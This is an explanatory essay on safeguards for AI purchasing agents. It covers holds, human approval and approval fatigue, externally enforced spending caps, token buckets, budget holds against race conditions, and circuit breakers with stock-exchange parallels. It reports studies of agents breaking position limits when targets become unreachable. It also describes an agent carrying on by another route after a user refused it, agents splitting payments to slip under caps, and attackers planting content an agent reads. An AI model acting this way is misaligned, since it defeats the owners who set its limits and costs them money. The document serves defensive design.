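Refusal is the most reliable option, but it can stop the agent from doing its job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks any action without a known way to reverse it or compensate for it at an acceptable cost. The test used six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The gate raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but retail scores mostly fell, and the score of one stronger model fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm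 the gate prevented.

A shopping agent that must refuse every irreversible payment can't buy much. Outright refusal is better suited to actions the job never requires, such as emailing the customer list.

A delay with a right to cancel often suits purchases better. Until the wait ends, the supplier has received nothing and the owner can delete the order at no cost. Suppose the shop's payment software holds every order until 9 a.m. the next day. The stock system freezes at 4 p.m., and by 8 a.m. the agent has queued 960 orders for paper bags. The owner sees the list and deletes them all. Without the hold, the agent would have emptied the account that evening. The list also makes the fault obvious, while a single $60 order would not.

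The hold has to last longer than *n* + *s*, the time it takes to notice the fault and stop it. If the software had released the orders at 6 p.m., an owner who looked the next morning would have been too late. Longer holds cause more missed deadlines and expired prices, so the owner might exempt the standing bread order, whose size and price hardly change.

The owner also has to choose what happens if nobody responds. If orders go out by default, the hold doesn't protect the owner on a day off, and if they lapse, the hold is in effect a request for approval. Some blockchain wallets can enforce a similar wait, while a card chargeback lets the payer dispute a payment afterwards.

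### Asking a person, and approval fatigue

Asking a person before any irreversible action seems sensible, because the owner may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the storeroom is full. The main objection is approval fatigue. People who get many harmless requests stop reading them and then approve the harmful one too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

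An automated check that uses a model to assess each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at stake. Even so, the gap is very large. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

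People seem to do better with everyday decisions, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones. Eleven of them let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance.

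Another group could set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have banned a whole category, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the actions they hadn't requested. The comparison between the groups isn't exact, since people with rules saw only the approval requests their rules triggered. But it suggests that an owner shouldn't count "ask me" as a limit on what the assistant does.

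An attacker can also ask more than once. If the owner approves bad requests a third of the time and judges each one independently, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) discusses locking the agent out after repeated refusals, which reduces the number of attempts but doesn't make the owner more careful. Even an agent that nobody is attacking may keep trying. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

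*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval instead of reviewing each action. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have missed the danger.

An agent that asks for approval of every action may be less safe than one that asks about only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and safety peaks well before the agent asks about every action. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session. Choosing which actions the agent should ask about is the harder problem. When reviewers for the same paper labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only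 moderately.

The owner can reasonably use reversibility to decide which actions need approval. The $60 orders from known suppliers are mostly compensable, so they can go through under a budget. The agent then asks only before it pays someone new, signs a contract or cancels a standing order. If that happens once every five days, the owner gets 73 requests a year instead of about 4,380. Each request should state the payee, the amount and what the shop could recover, and approval must come through a channel the agent can't use.

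How an agent asks for approval may also matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were reading them. A single list of the day's orders, which the payment software holds until morning, is more like a plan than 12 separate pop-ups are.

The owner can also measure whether the approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and planting clearly wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Once a month, the shop's payment software could insert a test order for 3,000 rubber gloves and block it whatever the owner clicks. If the owner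 approves the order, they should lower the amount the agent can spend without asking, and rely on a cap for the rest.

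## Setting spending caps that the agent cannot exceed

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to state the cap in its instructions, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay under it. If the shop's owner added "never spend more than $1,000 in a day" to the instructions, the agent would probably comply on most days. On other days it might exceed the cap because it gave more weight to a target that the owner had also set.

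### How often models break a limit

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight AI models 828 simulated economic decisions, such as setting wages, quoting prices and managing a fund. The fund cases included a position limit, a ceiling on the share of the fund that can go into one risky asset (20 percent, for example). In some cases the agent had only a return target. In others, someone else in the simulation, such as a manager or a client, pressed it to break the limit, or the user directly asked it to.

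In a longer test of 30 periods, the agent kept its memory from one period to the next. The researchers raised the return target every ten periods, and after the first increase no permitted trade could reach it. The last column of the table covers the ten periods after that increase. Each figure is the share of the agent's trades that broke the limit.

| Model | Return target only | Pressed by someone else | Asked outright by the user | Target out of reach |
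|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 42% | 0% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 12% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 81% | 0% | 100% |

None of the eight models broke the limit when the user asked them to, so all of them could recognise a breach when a request spelled it out. But GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broke it more than 90% of the time when nobody had asked. A test that only tries to persuade the agent to misbehave would have missed these breaches.

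The longer test is more worrying for an owner who relies on a trial period, because good behaviour under an achievable target was a poor guide to what the agent would do under an impossible one. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 looked almost perfect on single decisions, and every model kept to the limit for the first ten periods. Then the target rose, and seven of the eight models broke the limit in at least 90 percent of their trades. In matching runs where the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit.

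These were simulations, and none of the eight models is among today's strongest, so newer ones may do better. But the limit could be enforced without relying on the model. To score the trades, Ling and colleagues used software that read the size of each trade from the agent's order and compared it with the limit. A trading system that made the same comparison before carrying out orders could have refused every trade over the limit.

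### Keeping the cap out of the agent's reach

Software outside the model should therefore count the agent's spending and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. In *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly advises developers to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop and check the budget before each call. The count should come from the payment requests, because an agent's own tally may be wrong. Mona, the café agent, had probably lost track of its earlier orders, so it would have reported less than it had spent.

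The agent must also be unable to change the cap. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, a single request with an administrator's key deletes an organisation's hard spending limit in OpenAI's service for developers. An agent can therefore remove the limit if it has this key or can get it, for example by resetting the administrator's password through a shared email account.

Providers offer ways to separate these powers. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists a specific permission for setting or lifting a cap, which an owner can withhold from the agent's login. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes a system in which members of an organisation request higher limits and administrators act on the requests. The same arrangement suits an agent, which can explain why it needs more money but can't raise its own limit.

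People can also weaken a cap by accident. If someone lifts a Google Cloud spend cap, it won't trigger again for the rest of the month unless they also increase its amount. An owner who lifts it on the 3rd for one urgent job might run without a cap for four weeks. It would be safer to approve a fixed extra amount for that job and leave the cap in place.

### What each cap lets through

A cap can apply to one action, a period of time, one counterparty or everything the agent spends. The shop's owner might choose these:

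| Cap | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $200 an order | A single $20,000 order | A hundred orders of $200 |
| Per period | $1,000 a day | The paper-bag loop, after 16 orders | A small loss every day |
| Per counterparty | $300 a day to one supplier | The same loop, after five orders | Payments spread over many payees |
| Total | A separate account holding $5,000 | Anything beyond $5,000 | The loss of the whole $5,000 |

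An agent can get around a cap on single actions by splitting a payment. If the software refuses a $900 order, even an agent that is trying to be helpful may place five $180 orders instead. A daily cap counts all five toward the same limit.

A daily cap won't catch small, repeated overcharges that keep total spending below it. Suppose a supplier starts overcharging by $10 an order. At 12 orders a day, the shop loses $120, and its daily spending rises from $720 to $840, still under the cap. The loss comes to $43,800 over a year. Lowering the cap to $800 would expose the problem but also block ordinary orders on busy days. The owner would do better to have software compare each price with the last one paid.

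A cap per counterparty limits how much one bad supplier can take, but a fraudster can open several accounts under different names. The limit for payees the shop has never paid should therefore be zero until the owner approves them.

AWS recommends using several limits together. A limit on each cycle of the agent's work catches a runaway loop, a limit on each task caps the total cost of a single request, and a daily limit catches sustained overuse. AWS also suggests slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget, so that it doesn't stop abruptly on a busy day.

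These limits should belong to the account rather than to each agent, because separate limits add up.

The cap also has to count the full amount the user could owe or lose. A one-year contract at $100 a month should use up $1,200 of the cap on the day the agent signs it. A cap on a trading agent's order size may not limit losses at all, as the options agents described earlier showed.

### The token bucket

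If a daily cap resets at midnight, an agent with a $1,000 cap can spend $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:01 a.m. A cap that refills gradually, known as a *token bucket*, avoids this problem. Network engineers use it to limit data traffic, and *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, gives the standard definition.

The bucket is a running balance of what the agent may spend. It holds at most *B* dollars and refills at a steady rate of *r* dollars an hour until it is full. The software refuses any payment larger than the current balance and deducts each payment it allows.

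This sets a firm limit on spending over any period of length *T*. At the start of the period the bucket holds at most *B*. During the period it gains at most *rT*. Since the balance can't fall below zero, the agent can't spend more than these two amounts together:

spending over time *T* ≤ *B* + *rT*

The limit holds whenever the period begins, so the agent cannot get around it by spending just before and just after a reset at midnight. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) makes the same requirement part of an internet standard, where traffic must obey the rule "over all time periods".

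Suppose the shop's owner sets *B* at $600 and *r* at $50 an hour. In two hours the agent can spend at most $600 + 2 × $50, or $700. With no cap it could spend the whole $20,000. The bucket also caps each action, since it blocks any single order above $600.

The cap hardly affects ordinary business. If the agent placed all 12 of the day's $60 orders at once, ten would go through immediately. The eleventh would wait 72 minutes and the twelfth another 72.

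In the paper-bag loop, the agent tries to place a $60 order every minute from 4 p.m. The first ten orders succeed by 4:09, which nearly empties the bucket. The next succeeds at 5:12, and after that one order succeeds every 72 minutes.

| When the owner stops the loop | Spent with no cap | Spent with the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15 p.m. | $4,500 | $660 |
| 8 a.m. the next day | $20,000 | $1,380 |

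With the bucket, an owner who was away overnight would lose $720 more than one who reacted within 75 minutes, compared with $15,500 more without it.

The refill rate still allows slow overspending. At $50 an hour, the bucket adds $1,200 a day, but the shop normally spends only $720. An agent could waste the other $480 every day, or $14,400 over 30 days, without triggering a refusal. A lower rate would delay orders in busy hours.

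Network engineers often solve this by limiting traffic with two buckets, a small one for short bursts and a large one for the long-run average. The shop could add a second bucket that holds $1,600 and refills at $800 a day. Once the agent had used up the initial $1,600, it could waste only about $80 a day on top of normal spending.

Giving each agent its own bucket multiplies the total spending limit by the number of agents. Five agents with $600 buckets that each refill at $50 an hour could spend $3,500 in two hours, compared with $700 if they shared one bucket.

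The owner also has to decide whether the software refuses an order that exceeds the balance or queues it until the bucket refills. Queuing is better for ordinary orders but dangerous in a loop. By 8 a.m. the queue would contain 937 orders for paper bags. Even if someone had fixed the stock system by then, the orders would keep going out until somebody cleared the queue or the account ran out of money about 16 days after the loop began. With an overnight hold, by contrast, the owner reviews the orders before any of them go out.

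Token buckets are already common in the services that agents use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company uses one to limit how fast customers can send requests to its Claude models.

### When two agents spend the same money

A correct cap can still fail if two agents use it at the same moment. Agents often hand parts of a job to sub-agents that work at the same time. Suppose the shop's agent has $100 left in its budget and starts two sub-agents, one to buy labels and one to buy cleaning supplies.

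1. The label agent checks the budget and sees $100.
2. The cleaning agent checks the budget and also sees $100, because nobody has spent anything yet.
3. Each finds that its $80 order is within the budget, and pays.
4. The software records both payments. The shop has spent $160 out of $100.

Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on which step happens first. Neither agent disobeyed an instruction, so a better prompt wouldn't help. The problem is the gap between checking the budget and recording the payment.

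A *budget hold* closes the gap by setting money aside before the action runs, the way a hotel blocks an amount on a guest's card at check-in.

1. **Hold.** The label agent asks to spend up to $80. In one step that no other request can interrupt, the software checks that $80 is available and sets it aside.
2. **Refusal.** The cleaning agent asks for $80. Only $20 is available, so the software refuses.
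3. **Action.** The label agent places its order.
4. **Settlement.** The order comes to $74. The software records $74 as spent and returns $6 to the budget.
5. **Release.** If the supplier had rejected the order instead, the software would have returned the whole $80.

The amount available is always the cap minus what the agents have spent and what is on hold. If the software can't read these figures, it should fail closed and refuse the payment.

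The hold must also cover the most the action could cost. Hadrian, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, places a hold of $0.10 on each request by default. If ten requests ran at once and each cost $0.50, the holds would total $1, but the bill would be $5.

### Testing the race and the hold

*Token Budgets*, the catalog of 63 confirmed overruns, drew its cases from 21 software projects. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without searching for budget problems and found similar reports in 12. The failures are therefore less likely to be peculiar to the original sample, but this can't show what share of agents overspend. Eleven of the catalog's 110 entries involve agents that delegate work to other agents, and Khan reproduced the race condition behind these cases in an experiment using live model calls.

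Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. When the sub-agents checked the budget first and recorded their spending afterwards, all three calls went through, for a total of 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

Khan then tried four versions with proper safeguards, and none overspent in any of its 30 runs. Two used holds on a shared budget. The other two gave each sub-agent its own share in advance, which is safe but can be wasteful. With a budget of 60 units, each share was too small for a single call, so no work got done, but with 100 units all three calls went through.

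Khan turned off the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical. The result shows that the race can happen and that a hold prevents it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Holds can block calls that the budget would have covered. Nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until it finishes, so the software has to reserve a high estimate. In the version with a lock, which lets only one program at a time change the budget, each call reserved 31 units. Two reservations would have come to 62, just over the budget, so the software allowed only one call, although two would have cost 46.

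Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. The average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates accounts for much of the excess. A firm that spends $500 a day on its agents might need to set aside $3,000. Counting the text precisely before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

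The shop can set its holds more easily because a supplier usually states the price before the agent pays. A hold for paper bags needs only a small margin for delivery and tax. Large estimates are mostly a problem for charges that depend on use, such as model calls.

Many existing tools don't use holds. Khan ran the same retry loop through five widely used tools with a cap of two cents, and all five exceeded it in every run. Three limited the number of steps but not the price of each step. The other two checked the cost only after each call had finished. Khan's own software blocked the call that would have exceeded the cap and never overspent.

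The winning tool was Khan's own, but a four-line counter that used the same estimates did just as well when only one agent was spending. Khan's tool helps when programmers make mistakes. It uses a feature of the Rust programming language to reject code that tries to spend the same budget twice, so the version with the race condition won't compile.

The guarantee depends on the cost estimate not being too low. It fails for reasoning models whose providers also bill for hidden reasoning, because the usual output limit doesn't cover that text. It also fails if the provider reports a lower cost than it charges.

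### Retrying without paying twice

The hardest case for a hold is a payment request that gets no reply. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid but its reply was lost. If the software releases the hold and tries again as if the first payment had failed, the shop can pay twice while its budget shows only one payment.

The unique payment references described earlier solve this if the software ties each one to a hold:

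1. The software saves the reference with the hold, the payee and the amount.
2. Every retry reuses those saved details.
3. If the bank replies that it has already paid, the software settles the hold once.
4. If there is still no answer, the hold stays in place until the software can look up the payment or a person checks the account.

If the hold stays in place while the shop waits, the shop may refuse a good order, but it can't spend the same money again. Khan's software is even stricter and treats the full reservation for a failed call as spent.

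A reference protects only against repeats of the same purchase. In the paper-bag loop, the agent decides to buy again each time. The cap has to stop the resulting 75 separate purchases, because each has its own valid reference.

An agent's software should also stop retrying once a spending cap is reached. When an Anthropic customer reaches the monthly cap for its tier, requests fail with the same general error type as a rate limit, which usually clears much sooner. Automatic retries will fail until the next month begins or someone arranges a higher cap. The reply includes a more specific code that distinguishes the two, and the software should check it before retrying.

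### Spending alerts and hard limits

Providers also use "budget" for controls that don't stop spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. This difference used to be easier to miss. A forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an earlier description of a "monthly budget" that let requests continue after the customer had passed it.

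Google Cloud similarly distinguishes budget alerts from spend caps. Its alerts-only budgets send emails, and *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that customers who want them to stop spending have to build the automatic response separately. Its spend caps do pause new requests, but each one covers a single service in a single project.

Spending can exceed even a hard limit. OpenAI warns of slight overruns because enforcement isn't instantaneous. Google Cloud lets requests already in progress finish and charges for them, so it recommends setting the cap a little below the true maximum. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for one of Google's caps.

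A ten-minute delay would cost the shop about $600 in the paper-bag loop. Alerts can take much longer. AWS updates its budgeting data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it can notify the customer. The loop would empty the shop's account in about five and a half hours.

A limit can also fail to cover some spending. Anthropic lets customers divide their account into workspaces with separate limits, but a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop sessions of Anthropic's own managed agents. The organisation-wide limit does cover them.

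All these controls apply only to the bill for AI and cloud services. An owner who sets a $100 limit with the model provider may not realize that the agent could still send $20,000 to suppliers through the bank. The purchasing cap has to be set where those payments can be blocked.

The owner can test the cap by setting it to $50 and telling the agent to place a $60 order. If the payment goes through, the cap doesn't block overspending and at most alerts the shop.

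## Choosing what trips the breaker and how long it halts

The token bucket slows the paper-bag loop to $50 an hour after the first $600, but the loop continues until somebody notices it. A circuit breaker can end the loop, but the owner has to choose a signal that changes when the agent goes wrong, a threshold that ordinary business rarely reaches, and a halt long enough for someone to fix the fault.

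### Five signals, and who can forge them

In the last column of the table, the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a product listing or an email, but has no access to the payment software.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Can the attacker forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rate | Loops and sudden sprees | A single large order, or a slow leak | Not if the payment software does the counting, but the attacker can stay below the threshold |
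| Repeated refusals | An agent that keeps hitting a cap or trying a blocked payee | Anything the rules allow | The attacker can cause refusals but can't hide them |
| Repeated identical actions | The paper-bag loop | Repeats with small changes | The attacker can get the agent to vary its orders |
| Distance from an independent price | Overcharging and giveaways | Fairly priced goods that nobody needs | Yes, if the price comes from the seller or the agent |
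| Missing data | A frozen stock system | Wrong data that arrive on time | Yes, if the attacker controls the feed |

Refusals should be rare in a well-run shop, so even three in an hour are worth investigating. The software should count only orders that broke a rule. If it also counts failed connections, a supplier's broken website could halt every purchase. An attacker could also shut down the shop's purchasing by emailing the agent repeated requests to pay a blocked account. To limit the damage, the breaker could halt only payments to new payees.

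A rule against repeated actions can catch a fault that looks slow, such as Mona's ten orders to one supplier in two days. The rule has to count similar orders as repeats, because a language model might order 500 bags one time and 480 the next. Comparing only the supplier and the type of goods would catch both. The daily bread order would need an exemption.

A price check works only if the seller can't influence the price used for comparison. Suppose the software compares each price with the last one paid and allows a 5 percent rise. A supplier who raises the price 1 percent with each order would never trip the breaker, yet the price would double after 70 orders. Comparing against a yearly contract price or another supplier's quote would expose the increase.

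Attackers can also fake the source of a signal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines four hoaxes that moved real markets, including a false press release in 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. The hoaxes arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Software that checked only the name of the source would probably have accepted all four.

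Missing data is the signal closest to the cause of the shop's loop. The owner could allow a reorder only if the item's stock figure is newer than its last order. This would block the second order for paper bags, so the fault would cost $60. But if the stock system kept refreshing a wrong figure, the rule wouldn't stop the repeat orders.

An agent's statement that it is confident is a poor signal for deciding when to trip the breaker. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a kill switch that responds to confidence signals inside the model instead. A company using a vendor's model usually can't see those signals, so its breaker has to rely on what the agent does.

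### False alarms and delay

Once the owner has chosen a signal, they have to set the threshold that trips the breaker. A low threshold stops the agent sooner when something goes wrong but also halts it more often when nothing is wrong.

The shop's 12 orders a day average 0.5 an hour. If orders arrive at random times, a breaker that trips at three orders in an hour would give a false alarm about once every three days. A breaker that trips at six would rarely give one, but an agent placing a steady three orders an hour, six times the normal rate, would never trip it.

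The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) *rule* avoids this problem by adding up evidence over several hours. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s to spot faults in manufacturing. The owner has to specify a normal rate and a runaway rate, in this case 0.5 and 5 orders an hour.

Each hour, the software asks how much better the runaway rate explains the number of orders than the normal rate does. If orders arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing exactly *x* in an hour is e^(−λ) λˣ / *x*!. Dividing the probability at λ = 5 by the probability at λ = 0.5 gives 10ˣ e^(−4.5). The natural logarithm of this ratio is the hour's evidence:

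evidence = *x* ln 10 − 4.5

Each hour subtracts 4.5 from the running sum, and each order adds ln 10, or about 2.3, so an hour with five orders raises the sum by about 7.0. The software resets any negative sum to zero. The breaker trips when the sum reaches 9.2.

| Hour | Orders | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | +7.0 | 7.1 |
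| 5 | 4 | +4.7 | 11.8, so the breaker trips |

Without the reset, eight hours overnight with no orders would take the sum down to −36, and a faulty agent placing five orders an hour the next morning would need more than six hours to trip the breaker.

The threshold of 9.2 is roughly the natural logarithm of 10,000. For a CUSUM rule of this kind, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e raised to the threshold, so the shop should see at most about one every 10,000 hours, or 14 months of round-the-clock operation. If the agent starts placing five orders an hour, the breaker trips after about two hours. Six orders in a single hour trip it at the first check.

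Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes the guaranteed wait between false halts ten times longer but adds only about 20 minutes to the average delay in stopping a runaway. At five $60 orders an hour, those 20 minutes cost $100. Raising the threshold from 6.9 to 9.2 could prevent up to eight false halts a year at the shop, so it is worthwhile unless halts cost almost nothing or runaways are common.

These figures assume that orders arrive independently and at the same rate all day. If the agent normally places all 12 orders between 9 and 10 a.m., the breaker will trip every morning. The owner would need to set a different normal rate for each part of the day and revise those rates as the business grew.

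### Using the breaker with the cap

In the paper-bag loop, the agent tries to place 60 orders between 4 and 5 p.m., and the breaker trips at the 5 p.m. check. By then, an agent with no cap would have spent $3,600. The token bucket limits what the agent can spend before the check, and the breaker stops the slow spending that the bucket would otherwise allow all night.

| Controls | Spent by 8 a.m. the next day |
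|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| Breaker only | $3,600 |
| Token bucket only | $1,380 |
| Both | $600 |

If the software updated the sum after every order, the breaker would trip sooner, at the fifth order, four minutes into the loop. But more frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm, so the owner would need a somewhat higher threshold to keep the same guarantee.

The software should count attempted orders, including those the cap refuses. Once the bucket is nearly empty, the cap allows less than one order an hour. A breaker that counted only completed payments would then have a sum near zero and would not detect the loop.

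Each control also catches faults that the other misses. The bucket blocks a single $5,000 order, which would add only one to the breaker's order count. An agent that places five $10 orders an hour stays within the bucket's limit but trips the breaker.

Neither stops an agent that settles at 20 orders a day instead of 12, wasting $480 daily. The owner could run a second CUSUM with 1 order an hour as the runaway rate, which makes each hour's evidence *x* ln 2 − 0.5. At 20 orders a day, the sum would take about five days to reach 9.2. The shop would lose about $2,400 by then, compared with $14,400 over 30 days without the second CUSUM.

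### How stock exchanges set thresholds and pauses

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since 1988 and have changed the rules several times. In the US, trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. According to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. until the market closes.

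The thresholds used to be fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index. On October 27, 1997, a fall of 350 points, only 4.54 percent, halted trading for 30 minutes. Prices fell to the next limit within 24 minutes of trading resuming, which closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017 draft) notes that this led to wider thresholds based on percentages. Similarly, if a shop's breaker trips at a fixed number of orders and its sales double, a smaller percentage rise in orders will trip it.

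China set its thresholds low and close together. From January 1, 2016, a 5 percent move in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 percent by 1:12 p.m. and down 7 percent less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached both thresholds before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the breaker from January 8, after four trading days.

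The US thresholds of 7 and 13 percent leave far more room than China's for prices to settle after the first halt. Chinese share prices also tend to move more on an ordinary day, so China needs a wider band than the US, says Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. An owner setting a breaker should likewise start from how much the agent's spending varies in a normal week.

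Some pauses last only seconds. On May 6, 2010, US share prices crashed and largely recovered within the hour. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange company CME, described what triggered a pause that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500. Its price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened sharply. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (IFM, 2011).

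The E-mini reached its lowest price of the day just as the five-second pause began, and buyers returned soon afterwards. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with leading to the recovery. The company was judging its own system, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But five seconds is long enough for trading software to react, so CME's explanation is plausible.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager whose large sale helped start the crash kept selling until 2:51 p.m., more than five minutes after the pause.

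The right length for a halt depends on who has to act before it ends. Five seconds may be enough for trading software, and 15 minutes gives human traders time to read the news. Neither would help the shop, whose owner may be asleep, so its halt should last until someone has checked the cause. Suppose the shop's breaker trips at 5 p.m. and lets orders resume after 15 minutes, while the stock system is still frozen. With no cap, the agent would place 45 orders before the next hourly check, trip the breaker again and repeat this every hour. The account would be empty by about 11:17 p.m., less than two hours later than with no breaker.

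A halt must also reach every place where the agent can act. When US stock trading halted four times in March 2020, CME staff had to stop the related futures by hand, which took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), prepared by the exchanges and FINRA. Similarly, if the shop's agent can pay by card and by bank transfer, a breaker on the card alone would let it keep paying by transfer.

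### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. This is called the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how it could arise even if nobody panics.

In the 2017 draft's simple version, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, and both groups can adjust their holdings at any moment. The stock market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fractional fall. If α is 0.07 and the share opens at $100, the market closes when the price falls below $93.

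The possibility of closure changes what the optimists can safely do:

1. After the market closes, nobody can sell. An optimist who still owed money might be unable to repay it if the shares lost value, so the optimists must clear their debts before the closure.
2. To do so, they have to sell shares to the pessimists. The price falls until the pessimists are willing to buy, even if the pessimists own only a small part of the total wealth.
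3. The optimists can see this coming, so they start to sell before the price reaches the threshold.
4. Their sales make the price more volatile and more likely to reach it.

The breaker increases volatility more when pessimists hold a smaller share of the wealth. Optimists then have more influence on the price while the market is open, so the price has further to fall when pessimists set it.

In the model, a breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely but medium-sized ones more likely. In the published version, it can help investors overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and can hurt them if they trade mainly to share risk. According to the draft, regulators shouldn't choose a threshold from price records that predate the breaker. The breaker changes how people trade, so those records would understate how often it will trip.

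Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of further falls increased, and volatility rose faster near the threshold. These results fit the model, but a market near its threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls may unsettle traders even without a breaker.

To address this problem, Jian and colleagues compared the four days when China's breaker was in force with an earlier period when the index fell far enough that it would have tripped the breaker. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold only when the breaker was in force. Traders were also in more of a hurry to trade, while the supply of offers hardly changed. But ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall stayed about the same, so the study supports only one form of the magnet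 effect. It also covers only two days on which the breaker tripped.

The US halts of March 2020 provide evidence on the other side. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run these breakers, reports that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after one second, which left little time for a rush to sell.

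Researchers disagree about whether those halts helped. The exchanges' working group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the worst-hit stocks. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

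A circuit breaker may work better if it trips on something other than the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a mathematical model, that a halt triggered by volatility has smaller side effects than one triggered by price. Chen similarly suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading.

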